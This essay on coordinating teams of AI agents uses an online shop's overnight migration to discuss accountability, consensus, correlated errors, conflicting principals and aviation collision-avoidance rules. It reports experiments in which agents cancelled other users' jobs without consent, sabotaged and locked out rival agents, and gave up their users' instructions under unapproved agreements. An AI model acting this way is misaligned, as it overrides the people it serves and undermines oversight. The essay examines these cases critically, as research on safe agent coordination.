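The test finds only dangers that someone has written down as rules, and few people would think of the status page beforehand. Finding all the minimal dangerous combinations can also take a lot of computation, although a company can do this once in advance and then check each team quickly. Rules that need several conditions at once are common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, though this figure doesn't measure how often they cause harm.

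The company also has to repeat the check whenever the orchestrator adds an agent or someone grants a new permission. Han and Boyle propose keeping a record of each restriction, the assumptions behind it and the events that should trigger a new check. For the status page, the record would list another agent gaining permission to write to the shared folder as one of these events.

### Who answers for what an agent did

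Punishment may not deter an agent, so accountability has to rest with people. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountability gap, in which an agent causes harm and nobody can identify a liable party. Records, named owners and legal liability can each fill part of this gap.

Investigators use logs to establish what happened. If the log links the published addresses to three credentials, and those credentials to the people who approved them, investigators know where to begin. Booth and colleagues ask how to protect such logs from tampering and how to tie each action firmly to a person's authorisation.

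A named owner is a person who must answer for a particular decision. Han and Boyle want a named owner for every change that weakens future control, because the people who benefit from a faster system may not bear the risk. The shop should name the people who approve the team's combined permissions, extend an expired credential and authorise the erasure.

Liability gives the company a financial reason to be careful. Under the law of agency, a principal can be liable for what a human agent does on their behalf, including acts the principal never authorised, if an outsider could reasonably believe that they had. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how these rules will apply to AI agents, but they point to a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had given. The judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held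 the company responsible. The shop would probably have little success blaming a lost order on its payments agent. The case doesn't settle how to divide the blame when the chain includes agents from several companies.

One objection is that tracing a harmful act to a person doesn't make that person responsible for it. An engineer might sign a delegation token in the evening and then sleep while the agents make thousands of decisions. If one of those decisions causes harm, the engineer didn't choose it, may not have been able to foresee it and had no chance to stop it. The company can still use the log to blame the engineer, even though nobody was in control of the agents.

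A record alone makes no one responsible, as the objection says, but it can help people trace the decisions that led to the harm. Nobody decided to publish the addresses, but someone gave an agent permission to publish a whole folder, and someone else may have skipped the check on the combined permissions. Military commanders also answer for acts they didn't order, and they have the power to set limits and withdraw authority. An owner of agents needs the same power, and enough time and information to use it. If the engineer had no say in the permissions, responsibility belongs to the managers who set up the move that way. The company can owe its customers compensation in either case.

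This answer works best inside one company. Han and Boyle note that when a team spans several organisations, no administrator controls every copy or every way of acting, so there may be no single person with the power that ownership requires. Compensation also can't restore an erased order history, so the company should wake the engineer before the erasure and show them the test results. If the engineer signed at bedtime instead, the log would name them for a decision they hadn't really made.

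## Keeping reports true and decisions agreed

The engineer who approves erasing the old data won't have compared any records personally. The engineer relies on reports from agents, some of which will have relied on reports from other agents. Most commanders also have to make decisions based on reports, some of them second-hand.

A team of agents can fail to agree on what has happened, so that some act on one plan and some on another, or it can agree on an account that is false. Computer scientists have studied disagreement since the 1970s and can prove when a team can avoid it, but their proofs offer little protection against a mistake that every agent shares.

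### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills above a valley where the enemy waits. If both attack at the same time they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. Halpern and Moses credit this puzzle to Gray, who described it in 1978 (*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, 1990).

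General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing the message arrived, so B sends back a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A won't attack if it didn't. A therefore has to confirm the confirmation, and then has the same doubt B had.

No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If some plan could, there would be one that needed the fewest delivered messages. Under that plan, whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. A plan with one message fewer would therefore also work, which contradicts the assumption that this plan needed the fewest. A plan with no messages fails because B never hears about the attack.

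Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge. In many systems, members can still achieve something weaker, such as acting within a fixed time of each other.

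In the online shop's move, one agent closes the old checkout and another opens the new one. Over a network that may drop messages, nobody can guarantee that both changes happen at the same moment, but the company, unlike the generals, can choose a harmless mismatch. If the old checkout closes first and the new one opens only after receiving confirmation, a lost message leaves both closed until the agents try again. Customers wait a little, but no order goes to the wrong site.

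### Four members and one liar

In the Byzantine generals problem, every message arrives, but some of the generals may be traitors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), used it to study computers with a faulty part that sends different values to different places. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
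2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

A group of three cannot withstand a single traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must attack whenever the commander says "attack". By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander says "retreat". If a treacherous commander gives two loyal lieutenants different orders, one will therefore attack while the other retreats.

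Adding a fourth member solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three orders it has heard. In the shop's move, the orchestrator could be the commander, and agents A, B and C could be the lieutenants it tells either to switch to the new site or to wait.

| Who lies | Orders that A has heard | Orders that B has heard | Orders that C has heard | Result |
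|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, after the orchestrator tells everyone to switch | switch, switch, wait | switch, switch, wait | – | A and B both switch |
| The orchestrator, which tells A and C to switch and B to wait | switch, wait, switch | switch, wait, switch | switch, wait, switch | All three switch |

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f faulty ones, so forty agents can withstand thirteen. The minimum is the same even if the members only need to agree approximately, for example by attacking within ten minutes of each other.

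The protection takes many messages. Four members need nine messages to withstand one liar. With the original method, forty members need 1,521 messages to withstand one liar, 56,355 to withstand two, and more than 10²⁰ to withstand thirteen. Later methods need far fewer.

Signatures remove the one-third limit on traitors. If every general signs each message and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, a lieutenant who holds two conflicting orders signed by the commander has proof that the commander is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. The shop can do the same by giving each agent its own signing key.

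With or without signatures, these methods ensure that the computers agree, but not that what they agree on is true. If a faulty radar sends a wrong reading, every computer will use the same wrong reading. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several separate input devices for anything important. If the shop's orchestrator mistakenly reports that the payment records are complete, the agents will all agree to switch, and customers' payments will be missing.

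### Agents often fail to agree on a number

The proofs also assume that loyal members follow the procedure exactly, as ordinary software does, but language models may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents held the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another.

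Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, did much better than the smaller one. It succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions said that everyone was honest. Warning it that some agents might be malicious lowered that to 59.1%, although neither set of runs included any malicious agents.

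Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones. The groups succeeded even less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they seldom ended on an invalid result. In the shop, the move would more often stall than go ahead on a corrupted decision.

Both models are small and old, and newer ones would probably do better. But no model is necessary for this game. When everyone is honest, the rule "take the lowest number proposed in the first round" works every time.

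A fixed rule can also help against liars. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had fifteen honest agents try to agree on a number while liars tried to pull them towards opposite ends of the range. Before the honest agents saw the proposals, ordinary software removed as many of the highest and as many of the lowest as there were liars. In one set of ten runs with two liars, the honest agents agreed once without this filter and all ten times with it. The filter still worked when it was set to allow for six liars but there were none.

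These agents also ran on a small model, and a cleverer liar could evade the filter by proposing numbers in the middle of the range. Because the filter works only on numbers, it can't help agents choose between two written plans. Anand and Pappas still make a good case for handling the mechanics of agreement outside the agents' conversation. In the shop's move, each agent can judge whether its own part is ready, while a short program counts the confirmations and blocks the switch until all have arrived.

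### When one source lies

Anthropic tested how well an agent copes with a source that lies. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

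Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally scored closer to an agent that knew which scout was lying.

The liar could be detected because the agents' reports overlapped. If only one of the shop's agents can see the payment records, even a perfect listener has no other report to check a false one against. The shop needs at least two agents that can see each important fact, but this means giving more agents access to customer data.

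### When one member has the deciding fact

In another of Anthropic's tests, suspicion of unusual reports would have made things worse. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents should have led the group to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

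Most of these groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion had led them to the answer that their shared evidence favoured.

Psychologists have studied this failure in people since the 1980s. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts their method into 65 tasks. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that the town across the bridge has hotels with supplies. Only one agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The group must combine these two facts to rule out the bridge.

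Across fifteen models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Human groups also did worse on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Agent teams that copy human meetings therefore have the same problem, and adding members seems to make it worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven.

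Li and colleagues also tried to find out whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them. They changed the rules of discussion on eighteen of the tasks:

| Rule for the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discuss freely, with a secretary that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Give one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favourite, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
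| Reveal every fact in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that agents can use the facts once they have them. They mostly lack the habit of mentioning facts that other agents may not have. Agents can easily share everything when each has only a few sentences of information, but forty agents sharing a whole night's logs would fill one another's context windows. Having each agent first report its one or two most important findings uses much less context and gives most of the benefit. The models in the table are old, but in Anthropic's more recent test only one model came close to solving the problem through free discussion.

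### Why copies make poor witnesses

A common defence against a single bad report is to ask several agents and follow the majority. The argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters make their mistakes independently, a larger group's majority vote is more likely to be right.

Suppose five independent agents each have an 80% chance of being right about whether a database is complete. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

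10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If the five agents always give identical answers, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as any one of them, so the company gains no accuracy by paying for the other four.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Suppose the five agents all repeat one shared answer some of the time and answer independently the rest of the time. Each agent is still right 80% of the time.

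| How often all five repeat one answer | Majority is right | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 99.9% |
| 10% of the time | 93% | 95% |
| 50% of the time | 87% | 85% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

Copying hurts unanimous votes most. A person is likely to find five matching reports very convincing, but copies also match when they are wrong.

Anthropic's experiments contain many signs of copying. Agents gave their working copies of a game's code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to create something impressive, more than half the agents built either a program that draws scenes by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

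Agents also made the same moves at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in the short term by betraying the others, but all do better if they cooperate. Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another simultaneously, which ruined their total score. A group of people would probably have included a few who refused to betray the others.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 trials in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time. Some of this may come from the second agent inheriting the first one's mistakes, but the link between their failures weakened significantly when the second agent ran on a different model.

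If agents' failures are as closely linked as in these trials, a second agent would add almost no protection as a safety check. If each agent failed on 10% of tasks, both would fail on about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

### What different models and sources can add

The obvious remedy is to use different models, but it achieves less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent votes that k voters are worth is roughly

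k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the mistakes of two voters. With nine models and φ = 0.391, that comes to 2.18 votes.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, and did better on two similar tests. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions would count as four to six independent votes, so human panels also lose independence, but less than the models do.

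The sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "mistakes" may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But models also make shared mistakes in mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that, on one problem set, all 67 failed the same 5.2% of problems. No vote among them could have been right on more than 94.8% of that set, because a vote can only choose an answer that at least one model gave.

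Chen found that a mixed group of models beats copies of one model when its members are about equally good, but rarely beats the best single model. A weaker model makes different mistakes, but also more of them. The company behind the shop should therefore choose a second model of similar quality for its checks. That model may not need to come from another developer, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found no significant further benefit from changing developers once the model was different. The most similar pair in Kohli's study came from two developers, Anthropic and Google. The shop would also have to test the second model separately and, if another company runs it, let that company process customer records.

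Separate sources of evidence may be more useful than separate models, because three different models that read the same faulty order count would all report the same error. One agent can compare the number of orders in the old and new databases, another can log in as a sample of customers, and a third can compare the day's sales with the payment provider's statement. A mistake in the copying program might escape the first check but is unlikely to alter the payment provider's statement.

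These checks take time, add load to the data link and require more permissions. They also give each agent facts that the others lack, and free discussion fails in that situation. Each agent should therefore write down its findings before reading anyone else's, and the group should decide only when all the findings are on the shared record.

At least one agent must also be able to disagree. Li and colleagues instructed one agent in a group of four to argue against the others. On three of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. An appointed contrarian objects even without a reason to, which can disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts well.

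Protecting real objections is safer than ordering agents to object. The shop already lets any agent halt the erasure by reporting a missing record, so a majority can't overrule the one agent that has found a gap. But false alarms also halt the erasure. If each of forty agents independently raises one on 1% of nights, the erasure stops unnecessarily on about a third of nights. That would be tolerable for a step that can wait until morning, but not for each of the hundreds of smaller decisions along the way.

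### Why neither suspicion nor trust is enough

Anthropic points out that the lying scout and the hidden fact call for opposite corrections. An agent that gives less weight to unsupported claims will resist the liar more often, but it will also dismiss the one member that has the deciding fact. An agent that gives them more weight will listen to that member, but it will also believe the liar more often.

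Suppose 39 of the shop's agents report that the order history is complete, and one reports that 312 orders are missing. That one agent may be lying, or it may be honest and the only one that looked in the right place. Requiring a second agent to confirm the report protects the team from a single liar, but it also makes the team ignore an honest agent's discovery. If the team acts on any single report instead, it can use that discovery, but a liar can mislead it. Changing the number of agents required can't solve this, because exactly one agent makes the claim in both cases.

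People have the same problem, and Anthropic notes that human institutions don't solve it with one general level of trust. Courts discount testimony from people with something to gain, yet protect a lone witness. Reviewers of scientific papers weigh an author's claims against their own objections. Anthropic found that models can explain that sources have motives and that agreement isn't proof, but don't reliably act on this unless reminded. The effect of Berdoz and colleagues' warning suggests that instructions to "be sceptical" are a poor substitute for such institutions.

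The shop can get some of the same benefit by checking reports. An agent that reports 312 missing orders has to list the order numbers, and a program looks them up in both databases. The result doesn't depend on how many agents believed the report or how confident it sounded.

The team will be unable to check some claims before six in the morning, so the company can decide in advance which kind of mistake it prefers. Before the erasure, the team should believe a warning even if it comes from only one agent, because a false warning only means keeping the old data for another day. It should not accept an "all clear" from a single agent, even one that has been right all night.

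## Settling conflicts between agents with different principals

Agents can agree on every fact and still have conflicting orders. Suppose the online shop's finance department runs its own agent, which has until six in the morning to correct and close the month's accounts in the old payments database. The worker agent moving the payment records has to stop all changes to that database at two. Neither agent has made a mistake, and better reports won't help, because the disagreement is between the finance director and the engineer.

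Each agent obeys a single superior, as unity of command requires, but the rule fails for the group because nobody above both superiors has chosen between their orders. The shop has a chief executive who could choose, but agents from different companies may have no common superior.

### A budget too small for everyone

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people who share a resource too small for all of them. Their 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers sharing a token budget, programmers trying to get changes into a software release, patients seeking appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing a joint order or booking. In each setting, they compared a single agent serving everybody with a peer team, in which each person had an agent and the agents could message one another. They also used a silent team, in which each person had an agent but the agents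 could not send messages.

The budget scenarios show why somebody has to choose which jobs to run. In one, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens in total, and the budget was 100 million. Every job started automatically in the evening. Running together, they would use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget after about five hours, but most needed fifteen hours. If nobody intervened, the tokens would go to jobs that were a third finished and useless.

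The researchers' messages contained enough information for a sensible plan. Nadia's 40 tests would help executives decide on Monday whether to launch a product, while Rosa said her job could wait until Friday. All of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's ten experiments would have fitted into 99 million tokens.

Across 25 such scenarios, peer teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, while a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, peer teams achieved 12% and the single agent 32%. Silent teams achieved 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

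Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took at least one action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop, but the pattern fits a group in which nobody is responsible for setting priorities.

Other agents took actions that their principals had no right to request. The system let any agent cancel any job, and agents on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another AI model judged whether the owner had agreed. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

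Cancelling Rosa's job may well have been the right decision, but an agent working for one of her competitors should not have made it. The company could limit each agent to its own jobs, as it limits access to databases. That would protect Rosa, but then nobody could free the budget for Nadia's tests.

### What helped, and where it failed

One remedy is to appoint an agent that may cancel jobs. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which either controlled all the jobs or only advised the other agents. Scores rose at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent, but teams serving sixteen did not.

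The comparison favours the lead because the lead's basic instructions already told it to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares. The single agent's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". Some of the improvement may therefore come from the ranking rule rather than from having a leader.

The release scenarios help separate the two. Four programmers each wanted a change included before a deadline, but the changes had to pass tests on shared machines. The hardest scenario had one machine and not enough time to test all four changes. The table gives the value of the included changes as a percentage of the value the best feasible plan would have achieved.

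| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all four programmers | 79 | 79 |
| Peer team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team that knows the release manager's order of priority | 97 | 67 |
| The same, and the last change in the order drops out | 83 | 95 |
| Lead and team that know the order | 45 | 67 |
| The same, and the lead drops the last change | 95 | 96 |

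A lead without guidance made things worse. A clear order of priority nearly solved the problem for Opus 5 but not for Sonnet 5, whose agents also needed to know who would get nothing. An agent in last place can still occupy the testing machine with a change that has no chance of making the deadline. However, explicitly saying who would get nothing lowered the score of leaderless Opus 5 teams, so it isn't safe to add everywhere. Most of the variants with an order of priority had only about five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

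In the clinic, the agents mostly lacked firm instructions. An agent could get an urgent patient seen only by moving and rebooking someone's routine appointment, but agents often offered the patient a later day or a place on the waiting list instead. Missing information was rarely the reason. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all of them in 80% of the cases the team missed.

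This changed when three added instructions required agents to book an urgent patient for the same day, act on what they heard about a patient from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5, and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both teams then did better than a single agent, but the single agent was not given the new instructions. The clinic had in effect settled the conflict in advance by ruling that urgent patients come before routine ones.

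Written rules helped less with group orders. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease had asked for two plain side dishes so that his colleagues could spend more of the shared budget. A single agent honoured requests like this about twice as often as a peer team. Rules against overriding other people's choices helped, but the teams still overrode some choices and honoured requests much less often than the single agent.

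A superior can supply a missing ranking but can't make up for unread messages, and often the agent that placed the order had not read the request. A message containing the request had been sent to that agent in at least 94% of completed runs, but was in its context in only 47% to 67% when it ordered. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 47.4% succeeded if only a lead could place the order, only slightly more than the 45.5% that succeeded with no change. With software that refused the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

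### Three agents with incompatible orders

Some orders do not allow the kind of compromise that people who share a budget can reach. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program on the same server, each in a different programming language. At the start, none knew about the others. The experiment lasted up to four hours and had 120 runs per model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another, for instance by stopping each other's programs, cutting off access and disguising their own work. Nobody had asked them to do this, and each agent had an ordinary programming task.

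Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one agent withdrew and refused to escalate further. In a truce, all three agents agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, whereas 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised in writing, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflicting orders and asked for a person to step in.

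The 98% measures only how the runs ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out and restored their access later. The owner of a real server would also care about the hours before access was restored, when a more capable agent can do more damage. The three agents were also copies of one model, so they may have understood one another more easily than agents from rival companies would.

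### Is it disobedient to make peace?

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents went beyond a ceasefire and held a tournament to see which language made the program perform best. The Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed it the program, giving up their users' instructions under an agreement that no user had seen.

There is a good case for what they did. Only one of the three orders could succeed, and more fighting might have left nobody with a working program. An employee who finds that two colleagues have conflicting orders should stop and look for a fair solution, and a measurable test is fairer than a lockout.

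However, no user had asked for the fastest program. One may have chosen Go because its staff know how to maintain it. The test wasn't neutral either, since the Rust agent's reasoning shows that it expected Rust to win, looked for measures the others would accept, and wanted to avoid appearing to engage in "metric shopping". The user whose agent negotiated best may therefore have got the program it wanted.

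An agent needs nobody's permission to stop the sabotage and repair the damage, because no user had authorised it. Choosing the program's language is a separate decision that belongs to whoever is in charge of the program, and none of the agents had the authority to make it. Similarly, a lawyer may negotiate for a client, but the client decides whether to accept the settlement.

The agents could have stopped fighting, kept the original program running, and sent the test results to their users as a recommendation. Giving way without permission is easier to defend when nobody can be reached, waiting would do harm, and a person can reverse the result later. It also helps if the agent knows the purpose of its order, since conceding may serve a user who mainly wanted a working program by morning but not one who wanted a program that the staff could maintain.

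### When nobody has made a rule

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without hostility, because requesting it more often makes sense for one agent but helps hardly any of them when they all do it. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue were only trying to get their own jobs through, but the system accepted just 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

These agents had no other way to coordinate. Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on good practice, but warns that the forum's success would depend on their instructions, their motives and how willing the model is to collaborate. A queue that gives each agent one place at a time would not depend on any of these.

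Aviation has used such a fixed rule for decades. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is an onboard device that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid them, independently of air traffic control. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, TCAS warns pilots flying above 20,000 feet 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 35 seconds, it tells them to climb or descend, an instruction called a resolution advisory.

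The two aircraft may belong to rival airlines, and both crews may want to keep their altitude. Their devices agree on opposite manoeuvres as follows:

1. The device that first detects the danger works out whether climbing or descending would leave more room. Suppose it chooses to climb.
2. It sends the other aircraft a message that rules out climbing.
3. The other device chooses to descend and sends back a message that rules out descending.
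4. If both devices choose at the same moment and both pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher address number reverses its choice.

Each aircraft's address is a fixed identification number unrelated to the flight's importance. This makes it a good way to break a tie, because it leaves nothing to argue about. The devices repeat their messages every second until the danger has passed.

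### The collision over Überlingen

TCAS settled conflicts between aircraft, but not conflicts between its own instructions and an air traffic controller's. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, describes how a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002.

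A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and he was busy with a third aircraft that had arrived late. He didn't know that maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning on his screen. The direct telephone lines were also down, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger two minutes before the collision tried to call but couldn't get through.

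Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the problem and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed his advisory. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who knew of neither advisory, repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

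Each crew was following its own airline's instructions. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's orders as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, while the Boeing crew's manual told them to obey TCAS. The TCAS handbook called the device a "backup" to air traffic control but elsewhere told pilots to follow it even against a controller. The FAA points out that the collision would not have occurred if both crews had followed TCAS. They might also have avoided it if both had relied on the controller, but they collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

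In January 2001, a Japanese controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a jumbo jet to descend just as its collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb. The crew obeyed the controller, and the other aircraft followed its own TCAS advisory to descend, so both aircraft descended. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision at the last moment, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

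### Putting the machine above the controller

International training guidance from 1997 already told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. After the collision, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's aviation agency, urged governments to ensure that airlines' manuals also stressed this. The letter explained that the controller may not know that an advisory exists. Stronger international rules took effect in November 2003.

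The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the current rule for both pilots and controllers. Pilots must follow the advisory at once unless that would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre, and resumes this responsibility only after acknowledging that the flight is returning to normal. According to ICAO, warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or nearby ground take priority over TCAS.

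EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes an incident in which crews followed the rule. A controller told a Boeing 737 to climb, while TCAS told the Boeing to descend and an Airbus to climb. Both crews followed TCAS and reported it, the controller gave no more orders, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically.

The rule works only if everybody follows it. ICAO warns that a crew that ignores an advisory loses its own protection and limits the advisories the other aircraft's TCAS can give, making that TCAS less effective than if the first aircraft had none. AeroSafety World (2009) explains that version 7.0 of the software added to the danger because it sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when two aircraft within 100 feet of each other were both climbing or both descending. A later version corrected this.

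Pilots still often fail to comply with advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, report on radar data from nine million flight hours. Crews followed only 38% of advisories, and in 58% of cases they did not respond or flew the opposite way. Compliance was much better twelve seconds after the advisory, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. One response has been to give pilots more automatic help, such as an Airbus function that helps them follow the advisory. With agents, software can enforce an order of precedence directly, if someone has decided what that order should be.

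TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft, takes precedence over an air traffic controller only within narrow limits. Everyone involved wants to avoid a collision, the choice is between climbing and descending, and the controller has less information and almost no time. TCAS separates the aircraft and then returns them to the controller, without deciding which flight deserves the better route. If three agents disagreed about which programming language to use, a similar rule could make them all stop, but it couldn't choose the language.

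The shop's switch to the new site is closer to the aviation case. If an alarm wakes the engineer halfway through and they tell only the agent closing the old checkout to reverse, both checkouts may end up open. The engineer should still be able to stop the switch, but with a single command that returns both sides to a safe state together.

### Four ways to settle a conflict

A team with several principals can settle conflicts through a superior, a priority list, an arbiter or escalation to a person. An arbiter decides only the disputes that agents bring to it, using criteria their principals have agreed on, whereas a superior also runs the work.

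| Rule | Suitable conflicts | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| A superior ranks the work and may cancel it | Many jobs compete for one resource, and the principals accept a common leader | Everyone gets an equal share and little is finished; the most insistent agent gets more; others stop acting |
| A priority list fixes the order beforehand | People can foresee the conflict, or there is no time to discuss it | Agents have different lists; the agent in last place keeps using the resource; some ignore the list |
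| A neutral arbiter applies agreed criteria | The principals have no common superior, and someone can check the claims | One side chose the test; nobody checked the claims; the losing agent carries on anyway |
| The agents stop and ask a person | The conflict is rare and important, and the work can wait | Nobody answers; the person approves without looking; agents keep working while they wait |

The evidence for arbiters is the weakest. Neither Paliskara and colleagues nor Anthropic tested a neutral agent that decides between opposing orders. The arbiter in Anthropic's search for security flaws only judged findings, so no agent had to give up an order. An arbiter must be able to check what the parties tell it. In the group-order scenarios, Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the peer-team runs.

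Escalation can fail even when everyone does it correctly. The controller in Karlsruhe recognised the danger and tried to warn the right person, but the telephone didn't work. That person was busy, and when he noticed the danger he had less than a minute to act. Agents that escalate therefore need something safe to do while they wait for an answer. The three programming agents could have left the original program running, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its pilots need a rule they can follow without an answer.

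The shop can settle its finance conflict with a priority list written before midnight. The finance agent may change the old payments database until three, and after that the database is reserved for the move. If the accounts aren't finished by then, the list should require the finance agent to stop and complete them in the new database in the morning. If two agents have a conflict that the list doesn't cover, both leave the data as it is and wake the engineer. If the engineer doesn't answer, the agents keep waiting and the shop opens late.

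## Preventing collusion and the spread of cheating

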